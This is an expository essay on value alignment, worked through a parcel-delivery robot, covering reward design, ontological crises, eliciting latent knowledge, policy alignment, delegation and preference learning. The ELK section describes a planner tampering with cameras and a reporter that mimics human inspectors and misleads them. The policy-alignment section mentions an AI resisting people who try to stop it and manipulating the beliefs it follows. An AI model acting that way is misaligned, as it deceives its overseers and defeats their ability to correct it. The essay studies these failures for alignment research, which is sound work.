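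They say this is always possible because the agent's features can include everything it perceives and does. The action is then one of the features, so it can affect the observer only through them. But the list of assessments may be enormous. A shock sensor with ten levels, read six times during a trip, can produce a million different histories. If only the largest shock matters, ten assessments per action are enough, but this shortcut would fail if many small shocks could together crack the vase's glaze.

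Icarus, the programming language that Shapiro and Gervasio use for their agents, also limits which actions an agent may consider. Their simulated driver had 24 combinations of state and action, while a version that could try any action in any situation had more than 20,000. The restricted driver learned about a hundred times faster and still performed better after 250,000 steps. A shorter list of permitted actions should also save the observer some questions, though the experiment measured only learning, not the effort of assessment.

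An engineer who builds agents this way looks for risk in how the agent represents its user's interests. If that representation is poor, even a skilled agent may cause unwanted side effects, such as the vase going over the wall, which better driving wouldn't have prevented. People often blame such effects on a lack of skill.

Shapiro and Gervasio call the benefit the "be all you can be" guarantee. An aligned agent does everything it can to maximise human utility, and its designers know this before it starts to learn. The guarantee is relative to what the agent can perceive and do. An aligned robot with no shock sensor would replace every parcel and earn 0.784, the most it can earn without the sensor. The guarantee also assumes that the assessments are right and that the agent finds the best policy for its reward.

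A designer's own reward isn't always the best one to give a limited agent, so *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* treats the choice of reward as an optimisation problem. A robot that plans only to the end of the street would account for the delay from turning back but not for the broken vase at the door. The engineer might serve the observer better by penalising the robot immediately for driving on after a high reading, even though she doesn't mind the driving itself.

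Shapiro and Schachter also draw distinctions that let the principal rank the expected quality of an agent's behaviour. Herrmann and colleagues ask when a principal should delegate to an imperfectly aligned agent. They argue that the principal should weigh the agent's misalignment against the accuracy of its beliefs and its reach, meaning the acts available to it.

In the parcel example, a robot with a sensor and the wrong utilities can beat one with the right utilities and no sensor. Suppose the first robot values a late, intact parcel at 0.6 instead of 0.8. It computes 0.588 for a replacement, which is still between 0.5 and 0.98, so it follows the best policy and earns the observer 0.882. The second robot earns her 0.784. Any value between about 0.51 and 1 for a late, intact parcel leads to the right choices, so here the sensor matters more than knowing her exact utility.

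### When the agent's model changes

The engineer can give the robot the four values of *R*, or give it the observer's utilities and have it compute the linking distribution itself. Robots built in these two ways will behave the same as long as the probabilities don't change. But if better packing makes high readings harmless, the first robot will keep fetching replacements until someone updates its values of *R*. The second can adapt, but only if it can identify what represents "broken" in its world model, and do so again whenever that model changes.

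*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) uses "ontology" to mean the model with which an agent predicts and evaluates the results of its actions. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent replaces the model in which someone defined its utility function, and the function no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc's example is an agent that has learned classical physics and must keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, that model may contain no atoms as such.

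Defining utility on percepts would avoid the crisis, because the set of possible percepts doesn't change. De Blanc rejects this option on the ground that people build agents to change the world outside them, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. He proposes to translate the utility function instead. For each state *s* of the new model, a map φ gives probabilities for the states *o* of the old one, and the new utility is an average:

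*u*′(*s*) = Σₒ φ(*o* | *s*) × *u*(*o*)

The formula has the same form as *R*, with φ in place of the linking distribution, but φ comes from the structure of the two models instead of from opened boxes. De Blanc looks for φ and a second map in the opposite direction that together let each model approximate the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, the answer should be close to the new model's prediction. The translation should also preserve predictions about what the agent's sensors will show. He measures the mismatch by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A program then searches for the two maps with the smallest total mismatch.

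He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, φ matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one and split the middle cell almost evenly between the two old inner cells. The right end kept its utility of 1 and every other cell had 0, as most people would expect.

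That goal is easy because the agent's sensors show when it has reached the right end. If the goal were the third of the four cells, the same φ would give the five new cells utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. The agent would go to the fourth cell, next to the right end, but a designer who had counted from the left would have meant the third.

The 0.496 also differs from the 0.5 for a broken vase because it is a degree of resemblance between two models, not the chance of an event. Somebody can open the box and check whether the vase is broken, but no inspection could show that the middle cell is really the old third cell, because the four-cell corridor never existed. The observer's choices between gambles justify multiplying a utility by the chance of an event, but they don't obviously justify multiplying it by a degree of resemblance.

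Structure also can't distinguish things that behave alike. If an heirloom and a perfect copy play the same part in every prediction, swapping them in φ would fit equally well but would also swap their utilities. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states and becomes computationally intractable for large ones.

### When the observer's concepts point at nothing

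An observer and an agent can have different models from the start. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* treats a person as an expected utility maximiser whose utility depends mostly on latent variables in her model of the world. These are things such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which she infers from sense data. She cares about their actual state, not her estimate of it, and may never learn whether she got what she wanted. But because they are variables in her model, some may correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts.

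The pointers problem is to say which variables in the environment, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in the observer's model, and what "correspond" means. In Wentworth's example of what can happen without an answer, an AI shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She gives a low rank to worlds where she notices mass graves, but she misses killings that the pictures don't show. The AI may then conclude that she prefers genocides to go unreported.

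The agent could instead ask the observer to rank its actions, but that works only if she can predict their results and her model can represent them. A premodern thinker's model, for example, could not have represented genetic engineering.

Wentworth presents the difficulty as a dilemma, in which an AI that uses the person's model may predict badly, but one that uses a better model may leave her utility function without inputs. Suppose the parcel's observer believes that a parcel carried under a ladder loses its luck, and that an intact but unlucky parcel is worth half as much to her. A robot that used her model would make useless detours around ladders. If it used its own model, it would have no probability of "unlucky" with which to calculate her expected utility. An engineer who set that probability to zero would be deciding for her that luck doesn't matter.

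Many concepts should be easier to link than luck. Wentworth points out that "tree" names a pattern that recurs across the earth, so examining one tree helps to predict others. Even an alien with a very different model could recognise it. For concepts without such a pattern, de Blanc suggests finding out how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. The engineer could ask the observer what she would want if luck turned out not to exist. She might stop caring about ladders, or she might say that she still wants her family's customs respected. In the second case, the robot can avoid ladders out of respect for those customs, which both models can represent.

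### Getting the answer out of a trained model

An agent built on a language model can use the word "broken" correctly in conversation, but that ability is of limited help in setting its objective. The objective has to depend on what the model has inferred about this particular vase, and training may instead tie the objective to what a person would say about the vase.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) begins with a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planner searches for actions whose predicted results look good, and some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may contain information that something has gone wrong even though the predicted picture looks fine. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the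 world and a human's.

For the parcel, the predictor would forecast what the observer sees at her door. The engineer would then train a second component, called a reporter, to answer "Is the vase broken?" from the predictor's internal state, and score its answers against those of human inspectors. The reporter could be a direct translator, which answers based on what the predictor's state implies about the vase, or a human simulator, which predicts what an inspector would conclude. The two score equally when the inspectors are right. If an inspector misses a hairline crack, the human simulator gives the same wrong answer and scores higher than the direct translator.

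The Alignment Research Center analysed this as a game between a builder, who proposes a method for training the reporter, and a breaker, who looks for a case where the method fails. The builder tried several ways of making the training data richer, but none of them solved the case where the predictor's model of the world doesn't match the human's.

Other proposals reward a property that a direct translator should have. A human simulator nearly always reports an intact vase when the box looks clean, so the engineer might reward reporters whose answers vary more or respond more to changes in the predictor's state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter can use the predictor's state as a random seed to pick a possible world that fits what a human would see.

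By the observer's figures, a vase in a clean box is broken about 4 per cent of the time. Such a reporter would say "broken" for 4 per cent of clean boxes, chosen by scrambling the predictor's state. Its answers would vary and have the right frequency, but they would give no information about which vases had broken. If simulating a human is simpler and faster than translating, so is this trick, and a preference for simple reporters wouldn't rule it out.

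More generally, a flexible enough reporter can fit almost any set of answers. If the predictor's state contains thousands of numbers, some weighted sum of twenty of them will normally fit any twenty inspection results, even if it has nothing to do with china. More inspections rule out some of these sums, but they can't cover damage that no inspector can detect.

### Concepts that two models are likely to share

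Wentworth's own approach is to look for concepts that agents with different models would have reason to share. *Natural Latents* introduces the idea with two pictures. Alice draws random green and purple lines, then sends Bob a copy without the purple ones, and Bob adds purple lines of his own. Carol, who knows the procedure, wants to predict Bob's picture from Alice's. Once she knows the green lines, the rest of Alice's picture doesn't help her, and she could read the green lines off either picture. Anyone else who modelled the two pictures would have the same reason to single out the green lines.

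"Broken" is probably a good candidate for such a concept. A smashed vase rattles, shifts its weight in the box and looks smashed when someone opens the box, so a model that predicts any of these well is likely to track whether the vase is broken. A hairline crack has far fewer effects that a model could learn from. The robot may find no evidence at all of whether the vase belonged to the observer's grandmother, though this could matter more to the observer than the crack.

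*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* extends the programme to language by studying when, and how far, two separate models can come to agree on what a statement refers to. This work is meant to lead to numerical bounds on how well a neural network's concepts match people's. An engineer could use such a bound to decide whether to let the robot compute its own linking distribution or to keep opening boxes.

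The theory isn't ready for that use. The 2025 update of *The Plan*, a progress report on this research, describes natural latents as a major foothold and possibly the only rigorous one so far, but adds that the main focus has moved elsewhere. The survey entry *Natural abstractions* estimates that one to ten researchers work in the area full-time. It also lists related approaches, including condensation, Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts.

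Researchers outside this small group are also interested. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) study the alignment of human concepts with machine representations. Some of them work at a cancer centre, where a mismatch between a doctor's categories and a model's would matter in practice.

*A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026), written by a newcomer to natural latents, criticizes the literature for big gaps, too few good examples, and too much hand-waving in connecting the mathematics to them. A parcel would make a reasonable test case. A method would already be useful to the engineer if it translated "broken" correctly, flagged "unlucky" as having no counterpart, and reported that it couldn't tell an heirloom from a copy, because he would then know which questions to take back to the observer.

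## Whose probabilities the agent should use

The engineer's objective for the robot combines the observer's utilities with probabilities that he estimated by opening boxes. The observer has probabilities of her own, and he could have used those. With P for her probabilities and Q for the robot's, the two candidate objectives for a percept *x* and an action *a* are:

Σₒ P(*o* | *x*, *a*) × *u*(*o*)  (her beliefs)

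Σₒ Q(*o* | *x*, *a*) × *u*(*o*)  (the robot's beliefs)

Both score outcomes by what she wants. Whether they lead to different behaviour depends on what she and the robot disagree about.

### Two disagreements about one sensor

Suppose she agrees that the probability of breakage is 0.5 after a high reading and 0.02 after a low one, but thinks high readings are rare. Her overall breakage probability of 0.05 implies that 1 reading in 16 is high. The robot knows that the true rate is 1 in 2. Delivering every parcel fast is therefore worth 0.74 instead of 0.95, which is less than the 0.784 for careful delivery.

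If the robot had no sensor and the engineer had to choose one speed for all parcels, using her beliefs would leave her worse off by 0.044 per parcel. Her error changes the choice only because it is so large. Fast delivery is the better choice as long as fewer than about 41 per cent of readings are high.

With the sensor, the error does no harm, because the best action after each reading doesn't depend on how often high readings occur. The observer overestimates how well the robot's policy will do, at 0.968 instead of 0.882, but she would choose the same policy.

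The rate does matter for decisions made before the readings come in. The sensor adds 0.018 to the value of each parcel by her beliefs and 0.098 by the robot's. She would therefore not buy a sensor that cost the equivalent of 0.05 per parcel. She would also stock about six replacements for every hundred parcels, although the robot will need fifty.

Now suppose she thinks the sensor is worthless and puts the chance of breakage at 0.05 after any reading. She and the robot still agree about low readings, but not about high ones:

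| Beliefs used after a high reading | Deliver fast | Fetch a careful replacement | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observer's | 0.95 | 0.784 | Deliver |
| The robot's | 0.5 | 0.784 | Replace |

If half of the readings are high, using her beliefs reduces utility by an average of 0.142 per parcel when the robot is right, and using the robot's beliefs reduces it by 0.083 when she is right. Asking her more about utilities won't help, because she and the robot already agree on those.

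### The argument for using her beliefs

In *Policy Alignment*, Abram Demski argues that a helpful agent should side with the observer. He first called the proposal *policy approval*. The argument has four premises:

1. Leaving aside irrationality and limited computing power, what a person wants from a helper is that it does what she prefers it to do.
2. A perfectly rational person prefers the action with the highest expected utility by her own probabilities and her own utilities.
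3. Her preferences don't fix her utilities separately from her probabilities, as the Jeffrey–Bolker transformation shows, so her utilities may mean little without them.
4. An agent that combines her utilities with its own probabilities will sometimes do things she doesn't want.

Demski concludes that the agent should try to act on her probabilities and utilities together. Let *e* be the agent's state of knowledge, R(*e*) the action it takes in that state, and *s* a complete state of the world. The agent should choose the action *a* that maximises:

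Σₛ P(*s* | R(*e*) = *a*) × *u*(*s*)

The condition R(*e*) = *a* means that the agent does *a* whenever it is in state *e*. The observer is therefore judging a rule, which she can do without knowing which state the agent is in. Her beliefs about what *e* indicates are part of the sum. In the first parcel case, she thinks that half of the parcels with high readings would arrive broken, so a robot that followed the formula would replace them. Under policy alignment, a robot can still use its sensors, but it gives each reading the significance she would give it. In the second case, she would give the reading no significance, so the robot delivers the parcel.

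The alternative, which Demski calls value learning, uses Q in place of P. He gives three examples in which it goes wrong, and the most persuasive resembles the second parcel case. An AI has a plan that it expects to turn out very well, people expect the same plan to turn out very badly, and there is no time to test who is right. A value-learning AI carries out the plan but a policy-aligned one doesn't, and Demski thinks the policy-aligned one is right. He admits that one could question how this situation would arise, since a value learner that knew people like to be involved in big decisions might want safeguards against it.

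The other two examples depend on a more controversial idea, that an agent should choose its responses in advance using fixed starting beliefs, or a prior, instead of updating its beliefs as it learns more. In one, an imaginary and very reliable predictor called Omega makes an offer about a distant digit of pi. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for ten dollars. If it is even, Omega pays a large sum to anyone who would have handed over the ten dollars had it been odd. A person who doesn't know the digit may want her AI to be the kind that would pay the ten dollars. An AI that starts with a million digits of pi in memory knows the digit is odd and refuses. Demski accepts that this example won't persuade anyone who already thinks paying is a mistake.

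In the last example, the AI has the opposite problem and starts from a very broad prior with no information about our world. It might give a lot of weight to strange universes whose inhabitants offer to promote human values there if the AI promotes alien values here. It could accept such a bargain on humanity's behalf, though few people would approve. Demski doesn't think this particular scenario is likely.

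He also suggests, more speculatively, that policy alignment could make an AI easier to correct. A value learner that is sure of its plan can decide that people who try to stop it are being irrational, and resist them. A policy-aligned AI can be just as sure of its plan and still stop if it thinks people would want it to, though nothing guarantees that it will think so.

The robot can't read the observer's probabilities directly, so it has to use its own to estimate them. Demski regards this as the smaller risk, because a robot that knows the observer would strongly object to a plan won't carry it out, even if its own probabilities favor the plan. Things go wrong only if the robot is mistaken about what she believes or wants. But real people's probabilities are probably incoherent, so the robot must also decide which of her beliefs to take seriously, much as a value learner must decide which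 of her wishes to take seriously.

The third premise is also weaker for an engineer who has interviewed the observer. If she believes the chances she is told, he can separate her beliefs from her utilities well enough to load one into the agent without the other. Whether he should do so depends on the remaining premises.

### The lottery ticket

One reader of the essay objects that an AI should buy a lottery ticket if it knows the winning numbers, even if its owner doesn't know that it has them and would rather it didn't buy the ticket.

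Demski replies that the answer depends on what she thinks of the AI's beliefs about lotteries. If she thinks they are well calibrated, meaning that things the AI is 90 per cent sure of happen about 90 per cent of the time, she will like the rule "buy a ticket when you are sure it will win", and a policy-aligned AI will buy one. If she thinks the AI tends to be deluded about lotteries, she has no reason to want it to buy a ticket.

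The formula lets the AI act on knowledge the observer lacks, because it evaluates how the AI responds to each state of knowledge it might be in. The observer's probability that a particular lottery ticket wins is tiny, but the formula uses her conditional probability that it wins given that a well-calibrated AI is sure it will, which is close to 1. More generally, Demski says that if she trusts some algorithm's beliefs more than her own, the AI can use that algorithm's probabilities, because she would prefer it to.

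The reader objects that an AI that buys losing tickets is bad at maximising its owner's utility, so the example shows nothing wrong with the goal. Demski answers that no agent can maximise utility directly, because none can see the consequences of its actions in advance. Agents maximise expected utility as a proxy, and it is a bad proxy when their probabilities are bad. The reader would still be happy with an AI that somehow had the right utilities and perfectly accurate beliefs, but doesn't think it practical to build one. Demski worries that people would have no reason to trust such an AI unless it could explain why its beliefs were right. They might reasonably think it overconfident and want to switch it off.

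Demski's proposal works well when the observer trusts the robot about as much as she should. If the sensor is good and she refuses to believe it, she still loses 0.142 per parcel under policy alignment. The best remedy is to show her evidence. Ten breakages in the engineer's twenty boxes are about 16 million times as likely if the breakage rate after a high reading is 0.5, the robot's figure, as if it is 0.05, her own. Even if she initially gave the robot's figure a one-in-a-thousand chance, with her own as the only alternative, she should end up nearly certain of it. Demski's hard case arises only when there is no time for such a test, which will seldom be true of parcels.

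The same reader points out that if an AI can win approval for a plan by explaining it, then it can change the beliefs it is supposed to follow, and so manipulate its own objective. The engineer should therefore choose which boxes to open, because a robot that chose them could make its sensor look as good as it liked.

Another reader suggests a compromise in which the AI maximises the person's utility according to its own beliefs, but asks her first when its choice differs too much from what she would approve. This seems the best design for the parcel robot. After its first high reading, it would choose to fetch a replacement, which loses 0.166 according to her beliefs, so it would ask her first. The engineer could show her the opened boxes at that point, and her answer could apply to every later high reading.

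### When deferring makes sense to her

The observer can have good reason to let the robot decide even if she doesn't accept its probabilities. When the robot puts the probability of breakage at 0.5, she should want a replacement if her own probability, given the robot's estimate, is above 0.216. Suppose she thinks the robot exaggerates, and that only 30 per cent of the parcels it puts at 0.5 would arrive broken. Delivery is then worth 0.7 to her, which is still less than the 0.784 that a replacement is worth.

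She may defer to the robot even if she thinks it is probably wrong. Let *p* be her probability that the robot's estimate of 0.5 for the chance of breakage is right, and suppose that otherwise the chance is 0.05. Delivery is then worth 0.95 − 0.45*p*, which is less than the value of a replacement once *p* exceeds about 0.37. This threshold is below one half because wrongly delivering a parcel loses 0.284 in value, while wrongly replacing one loses 0.166.

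These sums cover one decision. Herrmann and colleagues ask what it would take for a person, the principal, to hand over every decision. They say that the principal "values" an agent if, for any set of options, she expects at least as much from letting it choose as from any option she could pick herself. She "totally trusts" it if, for every quantity *X* and every number *t*:

E[*X* | the agent expects *X* to be at least *t*] ≥ *t*

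E stands for the principal's expectation. Whenever she learns that the agent expects at least *t*, she must also expect at least *t*. Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that the two conditions are equivalent if the principal and the agent share utilities.

In a small example from Herrmann and colleagues, the world is in one of two states, and the principal thinks them equally likely. The agent gives the first state a probability of 0.8 when it is true, and the second a probability of 0.9 when it is true. The principal must bet on one of the states, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. On her own, she expects to break even. The agent isn't certain either, but it always gives the true state the higher probability, so she is sure to win 1 if she delegates the bet.

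In the first parcel case, the observer trusts the robot about any parcel for which it has a reading. Herrmann and colleagues build on earlier results that connect this sort of deference to accuracy, as measured by proper scoring rules. By her own beliefs, her forecast of 0.05 for every fast parcel has an expected quadratic penalty of 0.0475, while the robot's forecasts of 0.5 and 0.02 have an expected penalty of 0.034. She therefore expects the robot to forecast better than she does. But she doesn't totally trust it, because it expects half of tomorrow's readings to be high and she still expects one in sixteen, so she would let it decide about parcels but not about how many replacements to order.

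The observer who thinks the robot exaggerates also lacks total trust. When she learns that the robot's probability of breakage is 0.5 or more, her own is only 0.3. This doesn't affect the current choice, but it would affect other choices. If a late parcel were worth only 0.6 to her, and the robot knew this, a careful replacement would be worth 0.588. The robot would still fetch one, because it values delivering the first parcel at 0.5. She would want the first parcel delivered, because its expected value to her is 0.7.

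A principal can also distrust an agent's probabilities and still do well to let it make a whole class of decisions. Herrmann and colleagues imagine a principal who thinks rain is as likely as not and consults an agent that will put the chance at either 0.6 or 0.4. She thinks the agent is far too cautious, and that it will certainly rain if the agent's figure is 0.6 and certainly stay dry if it is 0.4. Someone will offer her a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't know yet. Whatever the price, she expects to do at least as well by letting the agent decide whether to buy as by deciding alone. If the price is between 0.4 and 0.6, she expects the agent to buy exactly when rain is coming, and at any other price it does what she would have done alone. But if the price is 0.9 and the agent's figure is 0.6, the agent will refuse a ticket that she would be sure would win if she knew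 that figure.

### Delegating when values differ too

Herrmann and colleagues prove a second theorem that drops the assumption that the agent shares the principal's utilities. They assume that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and utilities, that at least two consequences of unequal value are available in every state, and that any two acts can be combined into one that follows the first if some event occurs and the second otherwise. They also assume that an agent with no preference between two acts might choose either.

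Under these conditions, the principal values the agent only if she would rank acts as the agent does after learning what it believes and wants. Specifically, if she would then strictly prefer one act to another, the agent must strictly prefer it too. Also, if the agent thinks one event is more probable than another, she must then think the first is at least as probable as the second.

The proof turns any disagreement into a decision that she would regret delegating. Suppose that, for some combination of beliefs and utilities the agent may have, she would prefer act A and the agent would choose act B. Now suppose the agent must choose between two new acts. If it has that combination, the first leads to A and the second to B. If it doesn't, both lead to the same third result. An agent with that combination picks the second act. She expects to lose by this, and no gain in the other cases offsets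 the loss.

The robot from the previous section that valued a late parcel at 0.6 instead of 0.8 shows how demanding this is. It made the right choice after both readings. But if it had to choose between a parcel that was certain to be late and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of a punctual parcel and a 0.3 chance of a broken one, it would take the gamble, and she would want the late parcel. She can safely give it the decision it was built for, but not every decision.

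Herrmann and colleagues therefore distinguish universal delegation, which needs near-perfect alignment, from delegation in a particular context, which may not. When delegating in a particular context, the principal compares what she expects from the decisions she would face with what she expects from those the agent would face. The decisions can differ if the agent has greater reach, meaning access to options that she lacks.

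They illustrate reach with five boxes. Opening a box pays one of the listed amounts, each equally likely, and leaving it closed pays nothing. Alice faces a box chosen at random from the first three, and Bob faces one chosen at random from all five. Both have the same beliefs and want the same thing, and both open a box unless they expect a loss.

| Box | Possible payoffs | Average if opened | Who can face it |
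|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Bob only |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Bob only |

Alice averages 0.67 on her own and would average 1.9 if Bob acted for her. Even if he charged her an unwelcome fee of 1 every time, she would average 0.9 and still do better by delegating. Herrmann and colleagues add that she might even delegate to someone who was trying to minimise her payoff, if the worst of his options were better than the best of hers. An agent's reach can also be a reason not to delegate to it, because some of its options may be much worse than any of hers.

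In the parcel example, suppose a cruder robot packs every parcel in a padded crate before loading, because its designers wanted to sell crates. Nothing breaks, and the observer gets a utility of 0.9 per parcel. With a robot that has the sensor, her exact utilities and accurate beliefs, but no crate, she gets 0.882.

She could also try both arrangements and keep the better one. Herrmann and colleagues describe this as a bandit problem, in which someone learns which of several options gives the best results by sampling them, and they warn that this approach becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. It also requires her to see how each trial turned out, which she can't do when the vases are broken inside clean boxes.

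Their theorems assume that both parties maximise expected utility, which they admit is rarely true in practice. An AI system's preferences may be circular or change with the context. They argue that this strengthens the warning about universal delegation, since an agent that is hard to interpret can only be harder to trust than the expected-utility maximiser in their model.

### Several observers with different beliefs

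A robot that works for more than one person needs a way to weigh their interests as well as their beliefs. The usual standard is Pareto optimality. A policy meets it if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for someone else.

The economist John Harsanyi proved that when everyone agrees about the probable results of each policy, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights, *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ for two people. Critch and Russell (2017) show in *Servant of Many Masters* that this result does not hold when people have different beliefs.

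In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none, whatever the cake's colour. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

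The observer can make the same kind of bet with a neighbour who shares her robot. Each morning the robot can deliver one person's parcel first, on time (worth 1 to that person), and the other's late (worth 0.8), or it can carry both on a single longer trip, which makes both slightly late (worth 0.92 to each). Breakage is ignored in this example. Each morning the depot also takes a shock reading from an empty crate, which is unrelated to anyone's parcel. The observer thinks 1 reading in 16 will be high, and her neighbour thinks 3 in 4 will be.

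| Policy | Observer expects | Neighbour expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry both together | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Serve the neighbour first after a high reading, the observer first after a low one | 0.9875 | 0.95 |

No fixed weights on their expected utilities would lead the robot to the second policy. The robot serves the observer first every day if her weight is above 0.6, serves the neighbour first every day if her weight is below 0.4, and carries both parcels together if it is in between. In each case, at least one of them has an expected utility of no more than 0.92. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves the corresponding result for the cake, including at the borderline weights, where the robot is indifferent and could use the colour to break the tie.

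Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), give the general rule. The robot judges how well an action serves each person by that person's own beliefs, which is also what policy alignment recommends for a single person. (Demski says that his idea came out of a conversation with Critch.) The robot then gives person *j* a priority proportional to:

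*w*ⱼ × Pⱼ(the robot's observations so far | its actions so far)

People whose beliefs made the observations probable gain priority, and people whose beliefs made them improbable lose it.

The rule follows from treating the two people's outlooks as one decision problem. Imagine that a hidden coin, weighted by *w*₁ and *w*₂, decides whether the world works as the first person believes, with her utilities as the goal, or as the second believes, with his. A policy is Pareto optimal for the two people exactly when it is the best policy for this problem for some choice of weights. The robot never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence about how the coin landed, and it uses Bayes' rule to update the priority it gives each person. If both people have the same beliefs, the observations give no evidence about the coin, so the priorities stay fixed at Harsanyi's weights.

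Suppose the observer and her neighbour start with equal weights, which have to come from negotiation because their utilities have no common unit. After a high reading, their priorities are 1/16 and 3/4, a ratio of 1 to 12, so the robot serves the neighbour first. After a low reading, their priorities are 15/16 and 1/4, a ratio of 15 to 4, so the robot serves the observer first. The second row of the table shows this policy.

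The priorities carry over from one morning to the next. Suppose the true chance of a high reading is one half. After ten mornings with five high readings, the neighbour's priority is about 336 times hers. The robot will now serve him first every morning, and she would need five low readings in a row to come first again. His estimate of 3 in 4 was also wrong, but it fitted the readings better than hers.

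Both would accept this arrangement at the start, but only because they disagree about the facts. Each expects to gain from the bet, and at least one of them must be mistaken. On the scales used here, serving one of them first always produces a total of 1.8, while carrying both parcels together produces 1.84.

The theorem also assumes that each person knows exactly what the other believes and doesn't want to revise their own beliefs in response. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical. Critch considers it unrealistic when one person knows the other has seen evidence she hasn't, because she should then learn from the other's opinion instead of betting against it. He also notes that even serving one person and ignoring the other is Pareto optimal, so the theorem doesn't determine which weights they should choose. He adds that it leaves out what each could get by refusing to share a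 robot, and that people may misreport their beliefs to get a better deal.

For these two neighbours, the engineer could publish the depot's past readings. Both estimates should then move towards one half, and once the neighbours agreed, neither would have a reason to bet. With equal weights, the robot would carry both parcels together.

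## Learning utilities from comparisons of behaviour

Developers who train agents on human feedback usually show the observer two recordings of the agent at work and ask which she prefers, rather than asking her about gambles. A program uses many such choices to estimate a reward for each step of the agent's behaviour, and the agent then learns to maximise its total reward. Suppose for now that a recording shows her everything that happens while it runs, including the state of the vase.

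### From choices to rewards

The program needs a rule that connects rewards with choices. The usual one is the logistic model, also known as the Bradley–Terry model. If *S*(A) and *S*(B) are the scores of two clips, she chooses A with this probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*S*(A) − *S*(B)))

If two clips have equal utility, the observer picks each one half the time. She picks a clip whose utility is higher by 1 about 73 per cent of the time, and one whose utility is higher by 2 about 88 per cent of the time.

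To fit a reward function, the program tries a set of rewards, computes the probability they give to each choice the observer made, and adjusts them to make all her choices together as probable as possible. The standard measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. A program that gave every choice a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

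In this model, the more reliably she chooses one outcome over another, the larger the difference between their rewards. If the rewards were her utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0, she would choose a punctual parcel over a late one 55 times in 100, and over a broken one only 73 times. No real customer would choose the broken parcel the other 27 times. Multiplying all three rewards by ten is more realistic, because she would then choose the punctual parcel over the late one 88 times in 100 and over the broken one almost always. The size of the rewards therefore depends on how consistently she chooses as well as on what she values.

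An observer who always chooses the outcome she prefers reveals less about her utilities than one who sometimes errs. She would choose a punctual parcel over a late one, and a late one over a broken one, whether a late parcel was worth 0.8 or 0.97 to her, even though the agent's best speed depends on which value is right. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use a similar example to prove that even unlimited error-free choices may not determine the best behaviour if the observer judges each clip only by the rewards in it. A standard gamble would distinguish the two values.

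### What she judges when a clip ends

The behaviour in a clip can have consequences after the clip ends, so the observer's choice may depend on what she expects to happen next. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each parcel it delivers intact and on time, and the engineer shows her two clips of equal length. In clip A, the robot delivers three such parcels and ends with a nearly flat battery, so she expects only one more delivery that day. In clip B, it delivers two and spends the remaining time charging, so she expects four more.

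Most methods assume that she compares partial returns, which are the total rewards within each clip. Clip A earned 3 and clip B earned 2, so she should usually choose A.

Knox and colleagues propose that she compares regret, the amount by which the agent's actions fall short of the best ones available. Let *V*ₘₐₓ(*s*) be the return the agent can expect from state *s* if it behaves as well as possible. Let *Q*ₘₐₓ(*s*, *a*) be the return it can expect if it takes action *a* first and then behaves as well as possible. The regret of a clip is the sum over its steps:

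Σₜ [*V*ₘₐₓ(*s*ₜ) − *Q*ₘₐₓ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)]

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that she compares bootstrapped returns. A bootstrapped return is the reward within the clip plus *V*, the further reward she expects from the state in which the clip ends:

Σₜ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + *V*(final state)

Here *V* is her own forecast, and it may be wrong. If both clips start from a position in which the robot could earn at most 6, and her forecasts are what the best behaviour would in fact achieve, the accounts give these predictions:

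| What she compares | Clip A | Clip B | Probability that she chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 3 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Regret (lower is better) | 2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Bootstrapped return | 4 | 6 | 0.12 |

Regret and bootstrapped return can rank the clips differently if they start from different positions. If the robot could have earned at most 4 from the start of clip A and 9 from the start of clip B, the regret would be 0 for A and 3 for B. An observer who judged by regret would then choose A about 95 per cent of the time, while one who judged by bootstrapped return would still usually choose B.

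Luck also affects them differently. After a high shock reading, a fast delivery is worth 0.5 on average and a careful replacement 0.784. If the robot delivers the parcel fast anyway and the vase happens to survive, the clip earns 1 but has a regret of 0.284. If the robot fetches a replacement and that one breaks, the clip earns 0 and has no regret.

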